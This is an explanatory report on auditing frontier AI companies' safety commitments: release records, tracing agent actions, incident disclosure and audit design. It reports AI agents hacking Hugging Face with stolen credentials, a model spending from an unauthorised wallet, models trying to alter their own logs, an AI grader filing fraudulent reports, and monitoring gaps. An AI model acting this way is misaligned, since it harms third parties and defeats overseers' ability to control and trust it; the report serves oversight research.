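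Unwritten decisions are harder to establish. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI from inside the company. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. If an executive approved a model in a meeting without minutes, an assessor working under such terms might learn of the approval but be unable to report it.

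### A tested model that never shipped

Consider an invented company with a model called Heron. Its framework requires a cybersecurity test before each release, and extra safeguards if the model scores 40% or more. On 4 May, the testers finish report R-17, in which checkpoint H-310 scores 31%. The company then opens the model to three groups:

| Entry | Internal use | Partner access | General release |
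|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 May | 13 May | 20 May |
| Checkpoint in service | H-310 | H-310 | H-342 |
| Test report | R-17, on H-310 | R-17, on H-310 | R-17, on H-310 |
| Safeguards | Activity monitor | Activity monitor, cyber filter 3 | Activity monitor, cyber filter 4 |
| Access | 2,400 employees | 12 companies | All paying customers |
| Approval | Head of research, 5 May | Chief executive, 12 May | Chief executive, 12 May |

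The last column lists a new checkpoint but the same test report. The checkpoint history shows that engineers continued reinforcement learning after the test and saved H-342 on 15 May, eleven days after the testers finished and three days after the chief executive approved the release. The chief executive can only have approved a product name, because H-342 did not exist yet. The filter also changed from version 3 to version 4, so any test of version 3 may not apply to the new one.

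The auditor would next ask the company to test H-342. If it scored 44%, the model met the trigger and the company released it without the extra safeguards. If it scored 33%, the company broke its promise to test before release but was not required to add the safeguards. There could also be an innocent explanation, that H-342 is only a compressed copy of H-310. In that case the history would contain a conversion job and no training jobs, and a short comparison of the two models' answers should be enough to confirm it.

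Someone outside the company would see little of this. The release date and product name are public, and a published report may give the 31% without naming the checkpoint. An outsider could run the same test on the released model and get a higher score, but the company could reasonably answer that the outsider had used different prompts or allowed more computing time per question.

Updates after release create the same problem more slowly. Anthropic has proposed a federal law under which developers would update a model's system card, the published report on its abilities and safety tests, whenever they substantially modified the model. Companies would still have to decide what "substantially" means. If a company sets the threshold at a five-point rise in a test score and issues ten updates that each add 1.5 points, no single update reaches the threshold, but the model gains 15 points in total.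 An auditor should compare the current version with the last one that was fully assessed.

As part of its compliance framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports it prepares under European rules for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is considered similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Releases are sometimes delayed, so an auditor who finds that OpenAI relied on the last exception should ask for the release plan as it stood on the day of the decision.

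### When outsiders tried to judge a release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). In 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish such reports for significant public releases. Google told critics that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April. Outsiders could not see which tests Google had completed by 25 March, but the dates and the public's access to the model were known, so the argument was largely about whether letting the public use a model labelled "experimental" counts as releasing it.

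OpenAI's GPT-4.1 raised a different question of definition, about what counts as a "frontier" model. The company released it to developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI issued the second version of its framework and promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4.5 and several others. If GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, OpenAI kept that promise. But OpenAI was also withdrawing GPT-4.5 from developers because, it said, GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at a lower cost. It is hard to see why the older model needed a report and its replacement didn't. OpenAI published some safety scores for GPT-4.1 in May and argued that the model was no more capable than o3, for which it had issued a system card.

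In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the more serious accusation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its operators, as well as against misuse by customers.

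OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said that indirect tests and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. Anyone could argue about the wording, because the framework, the system card and the "High" classification were all public, but OpenAI's defence depends on its experts' judgement, which outsiders could not inspect in the same way. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the complaint. OpenAI's current legal compliance framework can't settle it, because the company did not publish that document until 28 May (OpenAI, 2026).

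GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is closer to the Heron example. Before release, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past them across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers it had organised had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the Institute could not properly test that configuration, so its findings apply to safeguards that OpenAI later changed.

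Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the released version was safe. That is a fair description of the evidence, though OpenAI was right to fix the flaw before launch, and any fix makes earlier tests out of date. A company could avoid this problem by leaving a few days between the last change and the release, and promising to make no further changes unless the outside testers can repeat their work. A dated list of safeguard versions would show whether it kept that promise.

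OpenAI handled the danger of GPT-6 Astra by giving different users different levels of access. It began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming the "Critical" designation, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. It reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and the version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests.

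The designation, the rollout date and the refusals were public, and outsiders could test the refusals. But a careful launch does not show that OpenAI had safeguards in place during development, as its framework requires at this level. To judge that, an auditor would need a record of which safeguards were active on each earlier date and the names of everyone who could use the unrestricted version. The two days between designation and launch are not suspicious in themselves, because OpenAI had known of the possibility since early August.

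### How far internal use reaches

Companies tend to publish only general information about internal use. OpenAI explained in its November post that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the same post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that staff can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet, Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises at this stage. To use this information, an auditor would need the date each model received each permission.

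Anthropic has described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and OpenAI has disclosed that researchers used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex releases. Charnock and Mehta Moreno's study cites both statements as examples of what companies already share. The statements confirm that internal use began before release, but "widely" could mean a few hundred employees or nearly the whole company.

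Internal use can also stop and start again. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that it had withdrawn and later restored. For a model like that, the company should record each period of use separately, along with the reason for the withdrawal, any changes to the model or its safeguards, and who approved its return. If engineers retrained the model in the meantime, the restored version also needs its own test report.

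A company that holds back a release may still use the model internally. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. An auditor should ask whether any employees kept access to it, and for what work.

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and their co-authors propose a list of facts that developers should disclose about the models they use internally. The list includes the approximate number of employees with access, the kinds of task, the uses the company prohibits, and how long the models typically work without human direction. Developers would also report the share of changes to their training software that a human expert reviews. The researchers suggest updating test scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

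Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Revealing a sudden shift of computing power to internal work could alert competitors to a new model and push them to speed up their own research. The researchers suggest publishing summaries, delaying some details, and sharing the rest confidentially with regulators or trusted reviewers. They concede that this won't protect a company from embarrassment if reviewers dislike what they find, which seems acceptable. California and New York already require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

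### Measuring internal use

One measure on the list is the share of a company's internal inference (the computing work of running models for its own staff) that goes to internally deployed models. The researchers would accept FLOP, chip-hours or tokens as the unit, but the choice can change the result a lot. If an unreleased model produces 20% of the tokens and uses ten times as much compute per token as the other models, it accounts for 71% of the compute. A company should therefore choose one unit and use it consistently.

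The researchers also suggest averaging over the month before publication. If employees began using a powerful new model three days before the end of a 30-day month, and it immediately took half of all internal inference, its average share for the month would be only 5%. Daily figures are much more useful to an auditor who wants to know when deployment began.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This disclosure is unusually specific, but the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, as the company acknowledged. A model might give too much credit to work done by a similar model, or misjudge who made the important decisions in a project.

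If the rating model wrongly labelled 10% of human-led work as led by Claude, and missed 10% of the work that Claude did lead, the true figure behind a reported 26% would be 20%. The February result makes errors of that size less likely, because the same mistakes would have produced a figure of at least 10% that month. This holds only if Anthropic used the same rating model and method throughout, and the work was similar. Outside reviewers could check by rating a random sample themselves. With 400 pieces of work, their estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to confirm a large rise since February but too large to distinguish 26% from 24%.

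The index also covers the company as a whole, while Anthropic's commitments apply to particular models. A Risk Report must cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Work that Claude leads under human supervision is not fully autonomous, so the 26% does not by itself trigger that rule. To apply the rule, an auditor would need to know which checkpoint did the work, how much of it people supervised, and when that changed.

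Anthropic may eventually have those details. Its policy includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for problems, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. If the logs record the checkpoint and its permissions, a reviewer could use them to work out when each internal deployment began and how far it spread. The reviewer would still have to test whether the logs were complete, for example by comparing randomly chosen employees' own records of a week's work with the company's logs.

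## Tracing an AI agent's actions back to the company that ran it

Deployment records show which model a company put to use, but not what the model then did. This matters most for AI agents, which are models with tools that let them run code, open websites and log in to services over many steps. If a company promises in its framework to contain or monitor its agents, a checker who finds a suspicious action has to establish whether one of those agents took it. That means finding out which model acted, in which run, who launched the run, and what the company allowed the agent to do.

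### The records a trace depends on

Suppose a hospital complains that someone logged in to its booking system with a stolen password at 14:07 on 3 June. The hospital's log contains a network address that belongs to a cloud provider, and the provider identifies the AI company that was renting it. If 1,000 of the company's agents were sharing that address and each made two requests a second, they made 120,000 requests in that minute. The company can find the login request among them if its own network log records each request's destination and the internal machine that sent it. The job log then links that machine to a run, and the run's settings list the model checkpoint it used and the employee who launched the run.

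| Record | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | The checkpoint, the settings, the purpose, and who launched the run | One run may contain hundreds of agents |
| Agent identifier | Which running copy of the model acted | Outsiders can't use it unless they receive it and someone can look it up |
| Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) | Which account or permission the agent used | Agents may share a credential or use someone else's |
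| Network logs | Which machines communicated, when, and how much data passed | Encryption usually hides the content |
| Tool calls | The commands the agent issued and the results it received | They may not show the effects on another organisation's systems |
| Reasoning logs | What the agent wrote about its aims and its permission to act | Written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading |

Reasoning logs can change how a reviewer interprets an action. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June in which an OpenAI model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. With only the payment record, a reviewer could not rule out that the model had mistaken the wallet for part of the test. But in its written reasoning, the model had questioned whether it had permission and then decided that the funds were "effectively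 abandoned".

A company should keep these logs where its agents can't edit them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### Hugging Face as an attribution problem

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Using AI, the company reconstructed the timeline in hours and worked out which credentials the attacker had touched. It could tell that the attacker was an autonomous system of agents, but it didn't know which model they used or who was running them. Account names were little help, because the agents had used real Hugging Face users' credentials.

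OpenAI had records of the runs but had not connected them with the attack. After learning of the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 19 July, a security monitor alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and staff traced this to a cybersecurity evaluation but still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

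Investigators found the connection on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the account where the agents had stored their files. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, since two unrelated attackers can steal the same password, but with the server name and storage account as well, coincidence was very unlikely. OpenAI published its first description of the incident on 21 July.

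It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. If it already had the name when OpenAI contacted it as a customer, the companies could have made the connection about three days earlier by sharing what they knew.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack began, a monitor flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the right evaluation, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run. Attribution inside the company therefore worked in June, but OpenAI made the wrong decision about how to respond. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked credentials, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

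### Which agents, and how many

Even after OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, it had to work out which ones had done what. Many of its research jobs had used the same credential for an internal service, so OpenAI could not use it to tell the jobs apart. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new jobs after the July alert. The agents also passed stolen credentials to one another, so the agent using a credential was often not the one that had found it.

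METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, counted about 1,200 agents communicating without authorisation, about 700 of which joined the attack. Each agent was a running copy of a model, and OpenAI attributes the attack to two models, mainly an unreleased research model and to a lesser extent GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model it was testing without the usual safeguards. The count covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked the investigators to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

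Activity outside those dates shows that different models can be behind incidents involving the same victim or the same stolen key. In May, agents in an unrelated run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. On 19 July, a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the internal service with material that earlier agents had left behind.

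OpenAI also had trouble accounting for every copy of the research model. Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI found that another checkpoint from the family was still in light use.

Sometimes one company develops a model and another runs the agent. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. The partners' configurations and controls also contributed to the incidents. Identifying only the model is therefore not enough to establish who was responsible. Records should also identify the organisation that launched the run, the one that set the agent's permissions, and the one that was supposed to monitor it.

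### How long it took to find out

Several other incidents came to light in 2026, often long after they happened. The table below gives the known dates for seven cases. The last column shows the time from the action, or its earliest known date, to the first disclosure to a victim, a government or the public.

| Incident | Action | Developer learned of it | Disclosure | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
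| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; public on 21 July | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | August; day unknown | Australian government on 10 September | 84 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026 | September; day unknown | Public in mid-October | About 110 days |
| File uploaded so that a model could cite it (OpenAI) | October 2025; day unknown | 25 May 2026 | Public on 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
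| Posts on a German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring 2026; exact dates unknown | Unknown, but weeks before disclosure | Outsiders on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed on 5 September | Unknown |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026; days unknown | Unknown | Public on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Breaches involving Gemini (Google) | May 2026; days unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September; day unknown | 3 to 5 months |

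The dates for the uploaded file come from two reports that appear to describe the same case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates the upload to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date of discovery. However, Forlini gives January 2026 as the date of the earliest of the 19 incidents listed on OpenAI's disclosure page in mid-October. OpenAI may have dated the case differently on that page, or one of the reports may be wrong.

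Four of the seven cases, all from OpenAI, have dates for both discovery and disclosure, at least to the month. In all four, OpenAI took longer to notice the agent's action than it then took to tell anyone. It learned of the Medicare case between 44 and 74 days after it happened and told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later. A rule requiring disclosure within a week of discovery would have shortened the total delay, but the action would still have gone unnoticed for at least six weeks. The pattern may not hold at other companies. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened.

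Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found the wallet case itself. The dates for the Medicare, Anthropic and Gemini cases don't show who noticed first.

Outsiders were the first to publish the wiki case, but OpenAI's leadership had already known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the public edit history, which was valuable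 because OpenAI did not control it. Outsiders can seldom do this kind of reconstruction because most services keep their logs private.

### Logs that nobody used in time

In October, OpenAI quoted the model's reasoning from the wallet case, so it must have kept the June log. It apparently had the evidence from June but only found it in September. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which suggests its earlier monitoring did not cover some of that traffic.

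Automated review can also miss misconduct. In another June incident that Forlini describes, a model bypassed access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An AI grader assessed the model's work, but marked some of the responses correct and did not consistently flag the behaviour. A company could accurately have counted this work as "reviewed", but an auditor would have learned very little from that. On 6 October, one of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. An auditor should therefore ask what each reviewer, human or AI, was looking for, and should recheck a sample of the logs.

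Fast detection may not lead to a fast response. California's complaint against OpenAI describes the 20 September incident that preceded the company's second pause. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours because it did not stop automatically and human reviewers had not yet stepped in. If that is right, the response would look much faster in a log of alerts than in a log of when the run ended.

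In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly. In the Hugging Face case, monitoring flagged harmful behaviour in June, but staff did not properly escalate and review the alert. A company that reported only the share of activity it monitored would not reveal that kind of failure.

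### What the figure of 80 counts

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that company officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

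The 80 cases may not all have been successful attacks by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI reported them itself, and nobody has separately confirmed them as cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state treats the Hugging Face attack as a single incident even though some 700 agents took part. An agent that briefly reached a website it should not have could presumably also count as one incident, although the public reports don't give OpenAI's exact rule for counting incidents.

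According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time California sued. If those 27 are among the 80, the public has no account of at least 53. The state says it doesn't know the full scope because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

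Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This count of organisations can't be compared directly with the 80, because one incident can affect several organisations and several incidents can affect the same one. OpenAI was still reviewing around 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months, so both figures may rise without any new misbehaviour.

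### Why these counts don't give a rate

To calculate how often agents misbehave, a researcher would need the number of incidents, including undetected ones, and the number of runs in which they could have happened. Neither number is public. If one company had 1,000 incidents and detected 2% of them, while another had 40 and detected half, both would report 20.

Differences in disclosure distort comparisons too. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, one group of cases taken from company publications includes 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or never caught. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own disclosures, according to ITPro's *OpenAI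 reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

A reviewer with access to the logs could roughly estimate the total number of incidents by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team found 60 incidents, the other found 20, and 12 were on both lists, the first team would have caught 12 of the second team's 20, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there would be about 100 in total. This assumes that the teams' chances of finding an incident are independent. If both teams easily find noisy attacks and miss quiet ones, the estimate will be too low. It also excludes actions that left no record.

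### Giving agents identifiers

One response is to give each agent an identifier that an outsider can trace. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, partly so that investigators would know whom to contact after an incident.

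In a practical version, the company would create a random code for each agent and store it with the run, the checkpoint, the permissions and the name of whoever launched the job. The company's network gateway, rather than the agent, would add the code to outgoing requests, along with a digital signature that outsiders could check. A website would record the code without learning anything confidential. If something went wrong, the website could send the code to the company, which would look up the run. The signature would prevent an attacker from framing the company by copying its name.

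In the hospital example, a code in the hospital's log would replace the search through 120,000 requests. Such a code would have been less useful to Hugging Face, because the agents reached its systems partly through other companies' services, which might have removed the code or never received it. Identifiers work best when traffic takes the expected route, which it may not do in the most serious incidents. A company could partly address this problem by giving every agent its own internal credentials and recording each one it issued. When a victim reported a suspicious server name or account, the company could then search all its runs for it.

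Visible codes also create a privacy risk. If an agent used the same code for weeks, websites could combine their records to follow the person it worked for. The company could reduce this risk by changing the code each session and keeping a private list that connects the codes. But it would then hold a detailed history of its customers' activity, and would need rules on who could search that history and when to delete it.

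Operators may have little reason to give their agents identifiers if websites block any agent that has one. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and leave the identifier out. So a missing identifier wouldn't show that a visitor was human, or that no major AI company was responsible.

### Keeping an incident record

OpenAI introduced its own reporting rules on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ITPro reports that any employee can flag a case and ask OpenAI to disclose it, though technical staff decide whether to publish. A report covers what happened, how OpenAI found out, and any harm. OpenAI can publish before it has fixed the behaviour, which should help others look for the same problem. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide which cases need further investigation, so an auditor would want to see the rejected cases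 as well as the published ones.

What such a system reports will depend largely on how incidents are defined. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The Next Web points out that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki case fits neither category neatly. A company could avoid this problem by recording every unauthorised action internally and deciding afterwards which to report.

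The record should give separate dates for the action, the first alert, the first human review, the identification of the run, the end of the activity, the notice to anyone affected, and publication. Companies could then fill in many of the unknown dates in the table above. An auditor could also see whether a delay came from weak monitoring, a slow investigation or a decision to stay silent. The company would need to keep corrections visible, because the date it "learned" of an incident may depend on whether it counts from the first alert or from when someone understood it.

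Reading the data adds to the expense of storing it. If OpenAI's 50 petabytes were all text, at about four bytes per token, they would contain 1.25 × 10^16 tokens. A small monitoring model with 10^10 parameters would need about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to read them, more than three times the pretraining compute of the hypothetical model in the earlier sections. Much of the data is probably not text, and investigators can search for particular accounts or addresses before using a model. But the calculation shows why logs need to include run and agent identifiers from the start, so that an investigator can go straight to the relevant run.

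Some of the record will have to stay confidential for a time. Publishing a security flaw before the software's developer has fixed it could help attackers, and an affected organisation may not want to be named. The company can still give the record to that organisation immediately and publish the dates and the type of action. If it also published a hash of the full record, a reviewer could check later that nobody had changed it.

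## Planning an outside audit

No auditor can read every job log, release record and agent transcript at a large AI company, so before the work starts, the company and the auditor have to agree on which claim to test, who will test it, what they may see and for how long, what the public will learn, and what happens if the result is bad. These choices constrain each other. Homewood and colleagues note, for example, that a company gains little from hiring AI specialists if it shows them only organisation charts and board minutes.

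### Which claim to test

The cheapest approach is to take each promise in the framework as written and mark it kept or broken. Readers can easily follow the result, but if a promise uses a vague word such as "regularly", two reviewers may well disagree about whether the company kept it.

For more ambitious reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest translating the company's promises into controls, specific practices that a reviewer can test. If the company promises to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, the controls might include naming two employees to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

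The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls, so it could turn "test thoroughly before release" into "hold a testing meeting before release" and then pass the audit. Before testing a control, an auditor should compare it with the original promise.

An audit can also get the details right and still mislead when a finding about one part of a company is treated as if it covered the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor may examine the flagship model while a preview version for partners has weaker filters. Engineers may give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Or the company may protect its public service well but leave the weights exposed in a research cluster.

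Stating the scope in the claim prevents some of these mistakes. Suppose the company claims that between January and June it completed a safety review of every model before anyone outside the training team used it. An auditor can work out from that sentence which records to request and what would disprove the claim, such as a single model with a late review.

### Taking a step and reducing a risk

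Even a precise claim may cover only whether the company took a step, not whether the step reduced any risk. Charnock and colleagues give an example from OpenAI, which reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who checked the coverage figure might have found it accurate for the activity it described and passed the company, even though some of the most dangerous agents ran without those monitors.

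To judge whether a safeguard works, an auditor has to try to defeat it. Charnock and colleagues suggest instructing capable models to escape the environments meant to contain them, then recording whether and how quickly anyone notices.

The auditor should report separately whether the company kept its promise and whether the safeguard works, because readers need to know both. If a company promises in its framework only to run a monitor, and does run it, the company has kept its promise even if the monitor misses 14 of 20 planted attacks.

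### Who does the testing

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review. The table shows three of their five criteria.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to protect sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluation organisations, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
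| Consulting firms | Low | Low | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

None of the six scores "high" on all three, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. An accounting firm might lead the review and hire an evaluation organisation for the technical work. Using several firms costs more, and if they share responsibility, it may be unclear which one is accountable for a mistake, so one of them should sign the conclusion.

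The ratings are the researchers' own judgements from May 2025, and the one for evaluation organisations is now dated, since METR has since worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The table also leaves out an advantage of law firms, which is that legal privilege in many countries can protect against disclosure of what they learn. That may encourage staff to speak freely, but it could also help a company keep a bad finding from the public.

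### What the auditor may see

Charnock and colleagues divide the evidence into systems, staff and documents, and expect most assessments to need all three. Documents show what the company decided, and staff can explain habits that nobody wrote down. With access to the systems, an auditor can check whether a safeguard behaves as the documents describe. The researchers recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. If the company refuses a request for more access, it should give the evaluator a specific reason.

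How much access an audit needs depends on how sure its readers have to be. Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels, differ mainly in the kinds of error and deception they can rule out:

| Level | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
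| 2: moderate | Careless safety work; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, given adequate compute accounting | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

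The researchers describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Level 4 would have to satisfy a rival government. It would involve several independent audit teams, inspections at short notice, physical tests of chips for tampering, and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal undeclared compute.

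Which level is enough depends on the claim being audited. At level 2, an auditor who has reproduced some of the company's tests can report that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, but not that it trained no other model.

### What deeper access to a model is worth

Companies are often reluctant to let auditors see inside a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps compared with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's size, number of queries and level of access, which ranged from the model's final answer alone to the activity in its internal layers.

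The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For the larger probes, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the final answer stayed at about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. Access to the model's numerical confidence added 0.08 on average, and access to its internal layers added about another 0.11.

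The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 for a probe trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98, and access to more layers added little. But probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, compared with 0.99 on the kind that was.

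These measurements come from simulations, so they don't prove how much access a real audit needs. The models in the first two tasks were small classifiers with five input features. Goyal and colleagues also used the right answers to train the probes, which a real auditor often couldn't do. A better method might achieve more with the same access. But some of their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than a typical run would.

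The second task is the most relevant to compliance, because a company could also deceive an auditor by answering test queries with a safer model than the one it sells. The experiment suggests that if the auditor sees only final answers, asking for more of them may not help. But Goyal and colleagues tested models, not company records, so their results don't show how many job logs or approval emails an auditor should request.

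### How many records to check

Simple probability gives a better guide to records. Suppose a company has a very large number of deployment records and 1% of them are faulty, perhaps because they name the wrong checkpoint. A randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that n random records are all sound is 0.99^n. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, the auditor needs to get that figure down to 5%:

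n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here p is the share of records that are faulty. For 1%, n is 299. For 0.1%, it is 2,995.

| Share of records that are faulty | Records for a 95% chance of finding one | Records for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If all 299 sampled records are sound, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all records are faulty. In a set of 100,000, nearly 1,000 could still be faulty. That may be good enough for a promise about normal practice, but not for one that a single breach would break. The auditor would have to read 9,500 of 10,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding the only faulty one.

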